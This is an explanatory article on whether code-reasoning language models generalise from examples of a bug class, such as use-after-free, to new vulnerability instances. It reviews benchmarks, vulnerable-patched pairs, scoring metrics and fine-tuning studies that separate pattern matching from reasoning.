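# Do Code-Reasoning Models Generalise from Known Examples of a Bug Class to New Instances?

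## What does generalising from examples of a bug class mean?

A code-reasoning model is a language model that reads source code and answers questions about what the code does, including whether it contains a security flaw. Researchers often show a model examples of known flaws, then test it on flaws that were not among the examples. Generalising means answering correctly about code that differs from the examples. How strongly a correct answer indicates generalisation depends on how the new code differs.

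### Bugs, patches and the public catalogues

A bug is a mistake in a program that makes it do something its developers did not intend. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit to do damage. NVD's *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database, defines this damage as harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that the attacker can read data, alter data or stop a system from working. A patch is the change to the code that removes the bug. Because programmers keep the history of their code, they have the versions from just before and just after each patch, which together form a vulnerable-patched pair.

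The public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each specific vulnerability its own identifier, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*. A second public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists the kinds of mistake that cause these vulnerabilities. The American non-profit MITRE maintains CWE, and its *News & Events* (2026) reports 956 weaknesses in version 5.0, released in October 2026. There are far more CVE records than CWE entries; the ranking behind MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) drew on 39,080 CVE records.

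A bug class is a group of defects that share an underlying mistake, and a CWE entry is the usual way to name one. An instance is one occurrence of the class in a particular piece of code, and a CVE record usually describes an instance. A variant is an instance that shares the mistake of some known bug but differs from it in place or form. CWE uses "class" and "variant" differently, only to mark how specific an entry is in its hierarchy, which runs from "pillar" through "class" and "base" down to "variant".

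### What a model does when asked

In the simplest test, the model reads a function (a named block of code) and labels it vulnerable or safe. It does not run the code, and it sometimes writes several paragraphs of reasoning before giving its verdict. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) poses the question in three ways. The model may have to say whether anything is wrong, with the option of abstaining. It may get a hint that names a bug class to check for. Or it may get code already known to be vulnerable and have to rank the CWE entries that fit. A good score on one of these tasks does not guarantee a good score on the others.

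*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) points out that deployed scanners read commit messages, author names and the verdicts of earlier analyses as well as the function itself, and that this surrounding text can sway the model's answer. Coding agents, which are models with access to tools, can also open other files, and this matters a lot for one of the two bugs below.

### Two cases of use-after-free

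A program requests memory from the system and later returns, or "frees", it. The system may then give the same memory to another part of the program. A use-after-free occurs when code keeps using the old address after the memory is freed. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights*, this class (CWE-416) ranks seventh among the most dangerous weaknesses of 2025 and second among those that attackers are known to have exploited.

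Here is an invented case in the language C, with the usual error checks left out:

```c
char *name = malloc(32);    /* borrow 32 bytes        */
strcpy(name, "guest");
free(name);                 /* give them back         */
printf("%s\n", name);       /* read them regardless   */
```

These four lines contain everything needed to see the bug, and swapping the last two fixes it. A crude rule that flags any use of a name after `free` has been called on it would catch this bug. But it would also flag safe code, such as a version of this program where a line between `free` and `printf` points `name` at new, valid text.

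CVE-2024-41010 belongs to the same class but looks nothing like this example. It was in the Linux kernel's networking code. The kernel kept a small data structure, `tcx_entry`, that two parts of this code could use at the same time, and it should have freed the structure only when neither part was still using it. The code tracked this with a true-or-false field, which could record that the structure was in use, but not by how many parts. When one part finished, the code set the field to false and freed the structure, even if the other part still held its address.

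The repair, as NVD's *CVE-2024-41010 Detail* describes it, turns the true/false field into a counter. The count rises to two while both users are active, falls to one when the first leaves, and reaches zero when the structure is safe to free. Daniel Borkmann's patch, *Fix too early release of tcx_entry*, adds fifteen lines and removes ten, across two files. These are the changes that matter most:

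```diff
  include/net/tcx.h         (the type of the field)
-     bool miniq_active;
+     u32  miniq_active;

  net/sched/sch_ingress.c   (one place that uses it)
-     tcx_miniq_set_active(entry, true);
+     tcx_miniq_inc(entry);
```

Someone who reads only the old version of the second file sees code that looks careful. It marks a structure as active before using it and, further down, checks that the structure is no longer active before freeing it. The word `true` might make a reader suspicious, but only the first file, a header that holds shared definitions, settles whether the code is wrong. This is why Zibaeirad and Vieira open the paper on their benchmark of Linux kernel flaws with this bug.

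The two cases show the difference between how a bug looks and its root cause. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes the security flaw itself from the surface features that functionally similar code shares. In the invented snippet, look and cause nearly coincide, because `free` followed by a use is both the visible sign and the mistake. In the kernel, the root cause is the type of a field, and that sequence never appears. A model that judges code by its resemblance to known bad code is pattern matching. It can get the snippet right but has no familiar sequence to match in the kernel.

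If bug classes are defined by CWE number, two bugs in the same class can have rather little else in common. According to MITRE's *CWE-416*, use-after-free typically results from an earlier error, such as poor handling of an unexpected condition or confusion over which part of the program should free the memory. The page's observed cases include timers left running after the program has deleted the object they refer to, one thread destroying what another is using, and, as in the kernel, a miscounted reference. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* calls the initial error in such a chain the primary weakness, or root cause, and the later one "resultant". NVD files CVE-2024-41010 under CWE-416, the resultant weakness, although the programmers' error was in counting references.

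A model's failure to find a bug counts against its understanding only if the model had access to the code that contains the cause. A model that misses the kernel bug when given only the second file did not have that code. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tested 13 models on 400 vulnerable-patched pairs and concluded that earlier studies had underestimated models by withholding context.

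### Three distances

Suppose that a model has studied the four-line snippet. New code can differ from it by roughly three distances.

The nearest kind of new instance is the same mistake in a new place. For example, another function frees a variable called `session` and then writes its contents to a log. The names and purpose of the code are different, but the order of events is the same. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao et al., 2025) calls these recurring pattern bugs, meaning similar errors that come from misusing the same function or piece of code. Finding them is very useful in practice because programmers repeat their mistakes, but it is weak evidence of reasoning because recognising similar code may be enough.

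More distant instances belong to the same class but take a different form. The kernel bug differs from the snippet in this way. So does a program that frees memory in one function and uses it in another, or in another thread, a possibility Wu and colleagues raise when describing how use-after-free bugs stay hidden. Resemblance to the snippet is little help here, because the model has to work out which code can free the memory, which code may still hold its address, and whether anything in the program keeps those two facts consistent.

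A test case is furthest from the examples when its bug class is absent from them. Suppose every example is a memory bug, and the test is a website that lets a logged-in customer open another customer's invoices because nobody wrote the check that should prevent it. This code doesn't free any memory, so any help from the examples must come from improving something more general, such as the model's tendency to identify the conditions the code relies on and check whether anything enforces them. Researchers test for this with a held-out class, which they deliberately exclude from the examples. *VulnLLM-R* (2025), for instance, scores its model separately on CWEs that were missing from the training set.

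CWE numbers are an imperfect guide to these distances. CWE lists double free, the mistake of freeing the same memory twice, as a peer of use-after-free. A researcher could train a model on one and hold out the other as an unseen class, but the two share much of their reasoning and vocabulary. The step from the snippet to the kernel bug may well be harder, even though both have the same CWE number. A claim that a model generalises to "unseen classes" therefore means little unless we know which classes it was trained on.

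### Four ways to supply examples

How the examples reach the model affects how much of the generalising the model must do itself.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples, here functions labelled vulnerable or safe, often many thousands of them. This adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its answers match the labels more often, but it doesn't specify why they should match. If vulnerable functions in the set tend to be long, or tend to handle network traffic, those features will help the model fit the labels just as the real flaw would.

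Few-shot examples are a handful of labelled cases that the user puts in the prompt before the code in question. They affect only that conversation and do not change the model. They are too few for a statistical regularity to emerge, but the model may still copy their superficial features.

A seed patch is the fix for one known bug, which a system uses as the starting point for finding others like it. It is only one example rather than thousands, but unlike a labelled function, it contains both the wrong code and the right code, and the difference between them helps identify the cause. In the patch for CVE-2024-41010, for example, a counter replaces a flag.

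A model that is given a stated rule doesn't need examples. Wu and colleagues use the term "security coding rule" for a short statement of how to use a function or piece of code correctly. Programmers call such a rule an invariant when a program must obey it at all times. For the kernel bug, the rule might be "free the structure only after every user has released it." This rule also covers the invented snippet, because the `printf` line is a user that has not yet finished. Whoever wrote the rule has already generalised from particular cases, so the model only has to judge whether a given piece of code complies.

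A system can combine these routes. Wu and colleagues' system uses a language model to turn a seed patch into a rule, then supplies the rule, with or without the patch, for each new piece of code. Success with such a system shows that the combination works, but further comparisons are needed to establish which part was responsible.

### What "unseen" can mean

All four routes add to what a model already knows, which is a lot, because developers train it on an enormous body of general text and code before any fine-tuning. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) note in *Learned or Memorized?* that publications about code models often leave out which datasets were used. It is safe to assume that the data includes the public bug classes, because CWE has been online for twenty years, with definitions and sample code. As a small example, GPT-5-mini correctly named MITRE as CWE's developer and 2006 as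 the year of its first release in the *CWE* entry of LLMpedia, an experimental encyclopedia that language models write from memory.

A bug class "unseen in fine-tuning" is one that the researchers left out of their fine-tuning examples, but the model has very probably read about it elsewhere. It may have seen the code under test, a public description of that particular bug, or general explanations of the class. Tests control for some of these kinds of exposure better than others.

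Researchers handle the first two by checking dates. For each model, *JavaVulBench* (2026) divides its test cases into CVEs published before the end of the model's pretraining data, which the model may have memorised, and CVEs published after. *VULPO* (2025) adds a test of 31 pairs of vulnerable and patched code from unseen CVEs for the same reason. Checking dates is a sensible precaution because copies of a fix spread. Borkmann's patch went into the main Linux kernel and also appears in the mailing list of openEuler, a separate Linux distribution, so deleting one copy from a training set would leave others.

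Choosing examples by date cannot make the bug class itself new. *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification* (2026) acknowledges this for a related task, choosing the right CWE from the written description of a CVE. Its small model chose the exact CWE for 75.6% of 1,000 records from 2023 and 2024. None of those records was in its training data, but similar vulnerabilities from the same years were. This task is also much easier than finding a flaw in code, because someone has already described what is wrong.

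Contamination, the presence of test material in training data, may distort results less than people fear. Djiré and colleagues made small changes to the inputs of eight openly available code models and measured how sharply performance fell, reasoning that models relying on memorised answers would fail when the input changed. On CVEFixes, a widely used collection of vulnerability fixes, sensitivity stayed below 0.1, while on some other benchmarks it reached 0.8. They suggest that the models may therefore be generalising from the data. This inference is weak, because a model that gave the same answer to every input would also show no sensitivity. The test also detects only memory of particular text, so it cannot show whether a model learned about use-after-free from a textbook.

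A held-out test can still be useful if it compares the same model's score on a bug class before and after the model receives examples of other classes. If the score improves, the model gained something from the examples that carries over to the held-out class. Without this comparison, a high score may reflect only what the model had already learned in general training.

### Counting right answers

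The choice of score matters as much as the choice of test. For example, a hypothetical detector run on 100 vulnerable-patched pairs might flag 97 of the vulnerable versions as vulnerable, but also 94 of the patched ones.

| Measure | What it expresses | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of vulnerable versions that the detector flags | 97 / 100 | 97% |
| False positive rate | Share of safe versions that it flags by mistake | 94 / 100 | 94% |
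| Precision | Share of its flags that are correct | 97 / (97 + 94) | about 51% |
| F1 | Precision and recall combined | 2 × 97 / (2 × 97 + 94 + 3) | about 67% |
| Pairwise accuracy | Share of pairs with both versions right | 3 to 6 / 100 | 3% to 6% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), an average that stays low if either is low. The last row is a range because the number of correct pairs depends on which errors fall in the same pair, and this can't be worked out from the totals. The detector cleared six patched versions, so it got at most six pairs fully right. It also missed three vulnerable versions. If all three belong to pairs whose patched version it cleared, it got only three pairs fully right.

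Recall and F1 alone make this detector look better than it is. Its recall is 97% and its F1 is 67%, but a program that flagged every piece of code without reading it would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and the same F1. That program's pairwise accuracy would be zero. Tossing a coin for each version would get a quarter of the pairs right on average, several times the detector's pairwise accuracy. Pairwise accuracy shows the detector's weakness because the two versions in a pair look almost identical, so a detector that relies on what they have in common must get one of them wrong.

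Precision also depends on how rare bugs are. Half of the invented set is vulnerable, a much higher share than in real programs. If the same detector ran on 10,000 functions of which 100 were vulnerable, with its error rates unchanged, it would raise 97 correct alarms and 9,306 false ones, and its precision would drop to about 1%.

When a system searches a whole project, there are no pairs to score, so researchers use precision and recall instead. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) tested two coding agents on finding 25 known use-after-free bugs. Codex, running GPT-5.4, issued 22 warnings, of which 10 were correct, for a precision of 45% and a recall of 40%. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, issued 51 warnings, of which 9 were correct, for a precision of 18% and a recall of 36%. These recall figures are far below the invented detector's 97%, but the agents had a harder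 job because they had to find the suspicious code before they could judge it.

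## How can a test separate pattern matching from reasoning?

Most tests of vulnerability detection use functions from many projects, some vulnerable and many safe. Suppose a model judges 70% of them correctly. It may have worked out which code can free a block of memory and which code still holds its address, or it may have relied on features that often accompany a flaw, such as the function's length. The score would be the same either way, because it counts only correct verdicts. To tell which it did, researchers need cases where the flaw appears without those features, or the features without the flaw, so that a pattern matcher and a reasoner would give different answers.

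### A classifier that only counts

One approach is to measure how well features that often accompany a bug predict it on their own. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, reduced each function to 23 syntactic metrics, such as the number of local variables, the depth of loop nesting and the number of memory allocations. They then trained an ordinary classifier on these metrics. The classifier cannot find a use-after-free by reasoning, because the metrics don't record the order of events. The functions came from PrimeVul, a collection of about 225,000 C and C++ functions, of which about 6,000 are vulnerable.

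| Detector | Preparation | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | Fine-tuning | 20.7% |
| Metrics classifier | Training on the 23 metrics | 20.3% |
| CodeGen 2.5 | Fine-tuning | 18.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Prompt only | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | Prompt only | 5.3% |
| Random guessing | None | 4.4% |

The difference between the best language model and the metrics classifier was not statistically significant. Even a classifier with a single metric, the number of local variables, kept more than 90% of the full classifier's F1. The best score on this mixed set therefore required no reasoning. But the researchers had fine-tuned the models that matched the metrics classifier. GPT-4o, which they only prompted, did little better than guessing, so it can't have been using code metrics effectively.

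Two detectors can reach equal scores by different methods, so Weissberg and colleagues also tested whether changing a function's metrics changes the model's verdict. Editing one metric in isolation would have produced unnatural code. They used real edits instead, taking the previous and next versions of each function from its project's history. For every edit they recorded the change in the model's prediction, Δy. They also recorded the changes in the 23 metrics, which a linear regression combined into one predicted change, Δs. Their measure of dependence was

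R² = 1 − Σ(Δy − Δs)² / Σ(Δy − mean Δy)²

This equals 1 if the metrics fully account for the changes in prediction, and 0 if they do no better than the average change.

R² was 0.42 for UniXcoder, 0.38 for PDBERT and 0.25 for LineVul, which have about 125 million parameters each. It was close to zero for CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2, which have around seven billion. Weissberg and colleagues suspect that the larger models use other simple features that the 23 metrics miss, because models that analysed the code more deeply should have scored better. That's a reasonable guess, but the experiment doesn't test it. Even the 0.42 is hard to interpret, since a real edit that adds variables and branches usually also changes what the code does. Weissberg and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden variable affecting both the metrics and the prediction would inflate the estimate.

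A trivial classifier is most useful as a minimum standard. If a model fails to beat it, the model's score is no evidence of reasoning, but a model that beats it may still be matching subtler patterns.

### Vulnerable-patched pairs

Size and complexity help much less when a detector has to separate two nearly identical functions. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, built PrimeVul partly to test this, after finding that older datasets inflated the models' scores. They manually checked samples of functions labelled vulnerable, and only 24% of the labels in Devign, a popular dataset, were correct. In CVEfixes, another dataset, 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions were exact copies of training examples. StarCoder2, after fine-tuning on the older BigVul dataset, had an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul and 3.09% on PrimeVul.

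Better labels do not stop a model from exploiting length or subject matter, so Ding and colleagues also collected 5,480 vulnerable-patched pairs whose two versions share at least 80% of their text. Smaller paired datasets already existed, but scoring each pair as a unit was new. A model can label both versions correctly, flag both, clear both, or reverse them by flagging the patched version and clearing the vulnerable one. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that a model that really reasons about code should flag the vulnerable version and clear the patched one.

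With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 12.94% of the pairs right, compared with 22.70% for random guessing. It flagged both versions as vulnerable in 54.26% of pairs and cleared both in 24.47%. Later models showed a similar contrast between tests on single functions and tests on pairs. In *TREAT* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 judged 69.5% of single PrimeVul functions correctly. On the pairs, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged both versions 72.4% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B cleared both 81.3% of the time.

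A score below random guessing may reflect only how often a model flags functions. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, show this with a detector that never reads the code and flags any function with probability p. It flags both versions of a pair with probability p² and clears both with probability (1 − p)². It gets the pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is also its chance of reversing the pair. At p = 0.5, which is a coin toss, it gets 25% of pairs right. At p = 0.9 it gets only 9% right, although it uses no less information than the coin toss.

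Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones. On average, this net score is zero for every blind detector, whatever its p, so a clearly positive value means that the verdict responded to the patch. For GPT-4 in the PrimeVul experiment it works out at 12.94 − 8.33, or 4.6 points. They tested 68 models on 1,000 pairs from PrimeVul and other sources, including these four:

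| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 |

The small Qwen3-8B had higher pairwise accuracy than Claude Opus 4.8, but it also reversed far more pairs, which suggests that more of its correct pairs were luck. GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 67.2%, barely above the 66.7% that a program would get by flagging everything. The net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero for 37 of the 68 models, and 64 of the 68 gave both versions the same verdict more often than independent answers would. Newer releases have since replaced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, so these figures are not an upper limit on what models can do. They show that most of the tested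 models based their verdicts mainly on text that the two versions share.

Getting a pair right doesn't prove reasoning either, because patched code often has recognisable surface features. The patched version was longer in 87.5% of these pairs, as one would expect if many fixes add a missing check. A model could do well by treating code with more checks as safer, without determining whether they are the right checks.

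Cichoń and Dmitruk found signs of such a regularity inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers instead of its answer. When the two versions were nearly equal in length, the probe ranked the vulnerable one as more suspicious in 78% of pairs, the median across 67 models. They ranked the written verdicts of six models in the same way, and the vulnerable version came out as more suspicious in only 50% to 57% of all pairs. But where the patch had removed code, the probe's median fell to 55%, close to chance. The models' internal numbers thus contain information about the patch that their verdicts don't reflect, and much of it seems to be about whether code was added.

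### When the function alone is not enough

All of these single-function results face a serious objection: whether a function is dangerous may depend on code elsewhere, as it did in CVE-2024-41010.

*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) examined functions from the most popular datasets and found that in almost all cases the function alone was not enough to determine whether it was vulnerable. Vulnerable functions were often vulnerable only because of how other code called them, and safe ones would often have been vulnerable with different callers. Ding and colleagues concede that their own single-function test "may be asking an impossible question".

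*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* describes CVE-2017-7875, a flaw in a function that assembles a message from pieces. The function stored the message's length in a number type that was too small for it, and the patch switches to a larger type. When GPT-4o was given only the patched function, it still reported a flaw, because the function requests more memory without checking that the request succeeded. However, the request goes through a helper function that ends the program if the request fails, so the problem cannot arise. A test that scores only verdicts would mark GPT-4o wrong, even though its reasoning was sound given the code it had.

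To supply the missing code, the researchers collected the functions that each function calls, two levels deep, and the relevant macros, type declarations and global variables. This came to about 13,000 tokens (word fragments) on average, roughly eight times the length of the functions being tested. Without the extra code, most of the 13 models were 50% to 55% accurate. With it, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 67%. It judged both versions correctly in 37% of pairs, compared with 25% for a coin toss, and flagged both versions in only about a tenth of pairs.

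This improvement can't be attributed to the extra code alone, because the prompts also named the true bug class and marked the relevant lines, which is far more help than a scanner would have in practice. The scoring also differed. In the scheme behind the 67%, GPT-4o graded the explanations, and a model got no credit for flagging a vulnerable version for the wrong reason. If a model flagged a patched version for an unrelated reason, it got up to four more attempts, and it failed only if it named the bug that the patch had fixed.

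That rule is defensible, because an unrelated complaint may result from missing code. But it also removes many false alarms by definition, which must account for some of the rise in the best models' precision from a little over 50% to nearly 80%. The rule also means that a coin toss is no longer the right comparison. Even with all this help, recall stayed below 50%, so the models missed or wrongly explained more than half of the flaws.

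Missing context therefore explains some of the poor results, but probably not all of them. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* covered systems that work on whole projects, including general coding agents, and still judged language models far from mature enough for reliable use on real software. It also warns that the model is not to blame for every failure of a larger system. Specialised detection systems sometimes did worse than general agents running the same model, apparently because a rigid workflow restricted the model's reasoning. RepoAudit, for example, uses the model mainly to extract paths through the code, then applies fixed rules to reach a verdict.

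It is also unclear what score a good reasoner should get on single-function pairs. If a function doesn't contain enough information to judge it, giving both versions the same verdict is rational. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure how well human experts do on their pairs.

### Edits that keep the meaning and edits that change it

Small, complete programs avoid much of the context problem, and researchers can edit them in controlled ways. A semantics-preserving edit, such as renaming a variable or adding a branch that has no effect, should not change the verdict. If it does, the model was relying on something other than what the code does. A stable verdict is less informative, since a model that flags every program is also stable. The test therefore also needs edits that change the code's meaning and should change the verdict, such as the patch in a vulnerable-patched pair.

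*SV-TrustEval-C* (Li, Branco and colleagues, 2025) combined both kinds of edit. It started from 377 files in the Juliet test suite, a public collection of artificial C programs. The files cover 82 CWEs, and each has a safe and an unsafe version of the same function. A generator put new control statements around the safe code, the unsafe code and an "impaired" block that does nothing useful, then set the conditions to decide which code would run.

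For example, a variant might contain all the vulnerable code on a path that the program never takes. A pattern matcher would probably label this variant unsafe because the dangerous lines are all present, even though following the conditions shows that those lines never run.

The generator produced 2,583 variants, from which the researchers made 9,401 multiple-choice questions for eleven models. The two strongest models scored as follows without examples in the prompt:

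| Question | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Does changing this data affect that function call? | 60.6% | 63.2% |
| Does changing this condition affect that function call? | 65.2% | 74.0% |
| Is this edited program safe, unsafe or impaired? | 41.6% | 45.2% |
| Which condition avoids the flaw and keeps the program working? | 31.2% | 2.7% |
| Which variant triggers the named flaw? | 19.6% | 28.9% |

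Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on pattern matching. In support, they report that many models called programs unsafe even when the vulnerable code lay on a dead path. They also checked consistency, by counting a correct answer about a variant only if the model had judged the original program correctly too:

consistency = (cases with both the original and the variant right) / (all cases)

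CodeQwen1.5 chose the right condition in 33.7% of the repair questions, the fourth kind in the table. Its consistency on them was 0% because it had classified every safe original as vulnerable. Its correct repairs therefore provide very little evidence about whether it understood the flaws.

However, the low scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers limited each answer to 50 tokens, enough to name an option but not to reason in writing, and they left out OpenAI's o1 because it was expensive and slow. The results therefore describe the models' immediate answers. Each question also let the model decline to answer, and GPT-4 and the Llama models often did so on the repair questions.

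This makes the paper's most dramatic result harder to interpret. In the simplest layout, adding control statements that do not alter the program's behaviour reduced GPT-4 Turbo's repair score from 66.3% to 0.6%. The model may have failed to follow the code, or it may have become much more likely to decline. Similar additions changed its score by at most about three percentage points when the task was to classify a program as safe, unsafe or impaired.

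### New classes and new dates

Held-out classes and date splits control what a model could have learned before the test. A correct answer on a held-out class can't come from fine-tuning examples of that class, but it can come from features that vulnerable functions of all classes share. For example, a detector that relies on the number of local variables might do just as well on a class missing from its fine-tuning set, because that number isn't specific to any bug class. A good score on a held-out class is therefore convincing only if a trivial classifier does worse.

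Nobody can hold out a bug class from a general-purpose model that has already been trained. The nearest substitute is to compare common classes with rare ones, as *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* does for ten broad CWE categories. The best F1 that any model achieved was between 0.61 and 0.71 for the six common categories, and between 0.40 and 0.56 for the four rare ones. The researchers interpret this gap as a limit on generalisation. They may be right, but two of the rare categories had only ten pairs each, and rare bugs may simply be harder to detect.

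Splitting data by date helps prevent a model from passing a test by recalling code it saw in training. PrimeVul uses the oldest 80% of its commits (recorded changes to the code) for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing. It also keeps functions from the same commit together, because developers often fix the same mistake in several places at once. Otherwise a model could train on one of these repairs and be tested on a nearly identical one.

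This protects tests of fine-tuned models, but it has no effect on GPT-4's general training data. Cichoń and Dmitruk acknowledge that four of the five public benchmarks they used are older than every model they tested. Contamination would normally raise scores, so it is unlikely to explain failure on pairs and is a much bigger concern when a model does well.

Li and colleagues saw a possible sign of contamination in Llama 3.1 8B. Its score rose from 60.7% to 86.2% when they presented the safe and unsafe Juliet originals together in one prompt, but fell from 36.9% to 12.3% when they did the same with the generated variants. Juliet often places safe and unsafe code side by side, so they suspect the model saw the originals in training.

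More ordinary explanations are possible, though. Seeing both originals makes it easy to spot what differs. The fall may come mostly from the scoring, which counts a group of questions as correct only if every answer in it is right. If 36.9% is the accuracy on single questions, as matching figures elsewhere in the paper suggest, two independent answers would both be right 13.6% of the time.

### Grading the explanation

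Researchers can ask a model to explain its verdict and compare the explanation with the known root cause. This catches a model that flags a vulnerable function because of a harmless line. *Beyond True or False* (2026) makes this comparison for 114 CVEs whose root causes human experts had verified. GPT-5 judges whether the model named the same cause, but does not check every step that led there.

A stricter grader could compare the whole chain of reasoning with a reference answer. But *ChainVul* (2026) notes that requiring an exact match may be too strict, because a model can reach the right cause by a different, equally valid route. A more lenient grader would accept a correct cause even if the steps behind it were faulty. This matters in practice because *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) found no relation between the quality of models' reasoning and the accuracy of their verdicts.

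Automated judges also make mistakes. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* reports that its researchers agreed with 91 of the 99 GPT-4o gradings they reviewed. Even a perfect judge could not rule out memorisation, because a model that has read the public description of a CVE may be able to repeat its root cause without working it out from the code.

### Two things or one scale?

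Li and colleagues' results suggest a scale between pattern matching and logical reasoning, though they treat the two as alternatives. They sorted their questions by the number of links between two pieces of code. When a condition controlled a function call directly, GPT-4 Turbo recognised the connection 81.4% of the time. With two links this fell to 16.1%, and with three to 6.0%. A model that usually follows one link but rarely three does not fit neatly into either category. On questions about data, however, the model did better with three links than with two.

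Scores like these also need a check for whether the model gives the same answer regardless of the code. CodeQwen1.5 got every one-link question about conditions right, but it correctly identified almost none of the cases with no connection. It seems to have treated everything in a program as affecting everything else.

In Weissberg and colleagues' study, changes in the metrics explained part of the variation in UniXcoder's predictions (R² = 0.42). The remaining 58% could reflect deeper analysis or simple features that nobody measured.

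A model can also reason and get the answer wrong. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* examined patched functions on which DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with DeepSeek-V3, a related model without R1's reasoning training. In 21 cases, R1 raised the false alarm. It overlooked the patch in two of them. In the other 19, it discussed the patch but wrongly concluded that the fix was insufficient, and in six of those it had reached the right answer before abandoning it. The sample is small, but a pairwise score would count all 21 cases as the same failure, whether or not R1 had considered the patch.

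## Does training on labelled examples carry over to new bugs?

Fine-tuning on labelled functions can make a model better at classifying functions it has never seen, even if the model learns only to match patterns. To find out what models learn from the labels, researchers have changed the safe code that accompanies the vulnerable examples, tested fine-tuned models on kernel bugs from a later year, and tested models on a different dataset from the one they were trained on.

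The models in these studies are small or old compared with the best models of late 2026. The fine-tuned ones have about 125 million to 32 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the strongest current models could learn from the same examples.

### The same flaws beside different safe code

Huang and colleagues use the term "semantic trap" for a fine-tuned model's reliance on surface features. Their test framework, TrapEval, has two datasets that share the same 24,747 vulnerable C and C++ functions, drawn from three public sources. The paired dataset adds 19,418 safe functions that are patched versions of the vulnerable ones, and the unpaired dataset adds 19,418 unrelated safe functions chosen at random. Since only the safe functions differ, any difference in results should come from them.

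They fine-tuned five open models of 6.7 to 8 billion parameters on 90% of each dataset and tested them on the rest. The method was LoRA, which leaves each of the model's original tables of numbers, W₀, unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

W = W₀ + BA

At the chosen setting, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 table, instead of the table's own 16.8 million. LoRA takes little compute and is widely used, but it may limit how much a model can learn.

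Qwen3-8B reached an F1 of 83.65% when trained and tested on unrelated code, and 66.06% when trained and tested on pairs. Llama 3.1 8B did about as well, and its results also cover training on one kind of data and testing on the other. The gap in this table is the share of vulnerable functions flagged minus the share of safe functions flagged. On complete pairs, it equals Cichoń and Dmitruk's net score.

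| Safe code in training | Safe code in test | Vulnerable flagged | Safe flagged | Gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 84.97% | 23.67% | 61.30 | 83.72% |
| Unrelated | Patched | 96.98% | 94.38% | 2.60 | 72.46% |
| Patched | Patched | 77.65% | 67.62% | 10.03 | 68.02% |
| Patched | Unrelated | 82.49% | 83.04% | −0.55 | 67.14% |

In the second row, the model flagged nearly everything, yet an F1 of 72.46% looks respectable. If a share p of the functions is vulnerable, a program that flags everything scores

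F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Labelling every function vulnerable would give an F1 of 71.8% on the full paired dataset, where 56.0% of functions are vulnerable. Llama's figures imply a slightly higher share in the test portion, about 57.2%, which would raise that baseline to 72.8%. The fine-tuned model thus scored marginally below a method that doesn't read the code. Qwen3-8B scored lower still, at 66.06% on pairs, although its gap of about ten points shows that the patch had some effect on its verdicts.

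A model that had learned to recognise the flaws by training on patches should also be able to tell vulnerable functions from unrelated safe ones. The bottom row shows that Llama could not do this at all after training on pairs, and Qwen3-8B managed a gap of only 2.2 points. What the models learned from one kind of safe code helped little with the other.

The 94.38% may be too high. Both datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, but the same Llama model flagged 84.97% of them in one test and 96.98% in the other. The most likely explanation is that the two datasets were split into training and test portions separately. If so, the model had trained on most of the vulnerable functions in the paired test and would naturally flag their nearly identical patched versions too. When Huang and colleagues trained and tested on pairs, they avoided this problem by keeping all the functions from one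 commit in the same portion, and the gap was still small.

### Harmless edits and larger patches

TrapEval also includes seven edits that don't change what the code does. They rename the function or its parameters, add comments, spaces or line breaks, insert code that can never run, or append a function that nothing calls. These edits lowered the models' F1 by 3.86 to 7.21 percentage points, so the models were using some features unrelated to security, but they kept most of their performance. This is weaker evidence of pattern matching than the failure on patches, especially since a model can ignore names and spacing and still rely on the general subject of the code.

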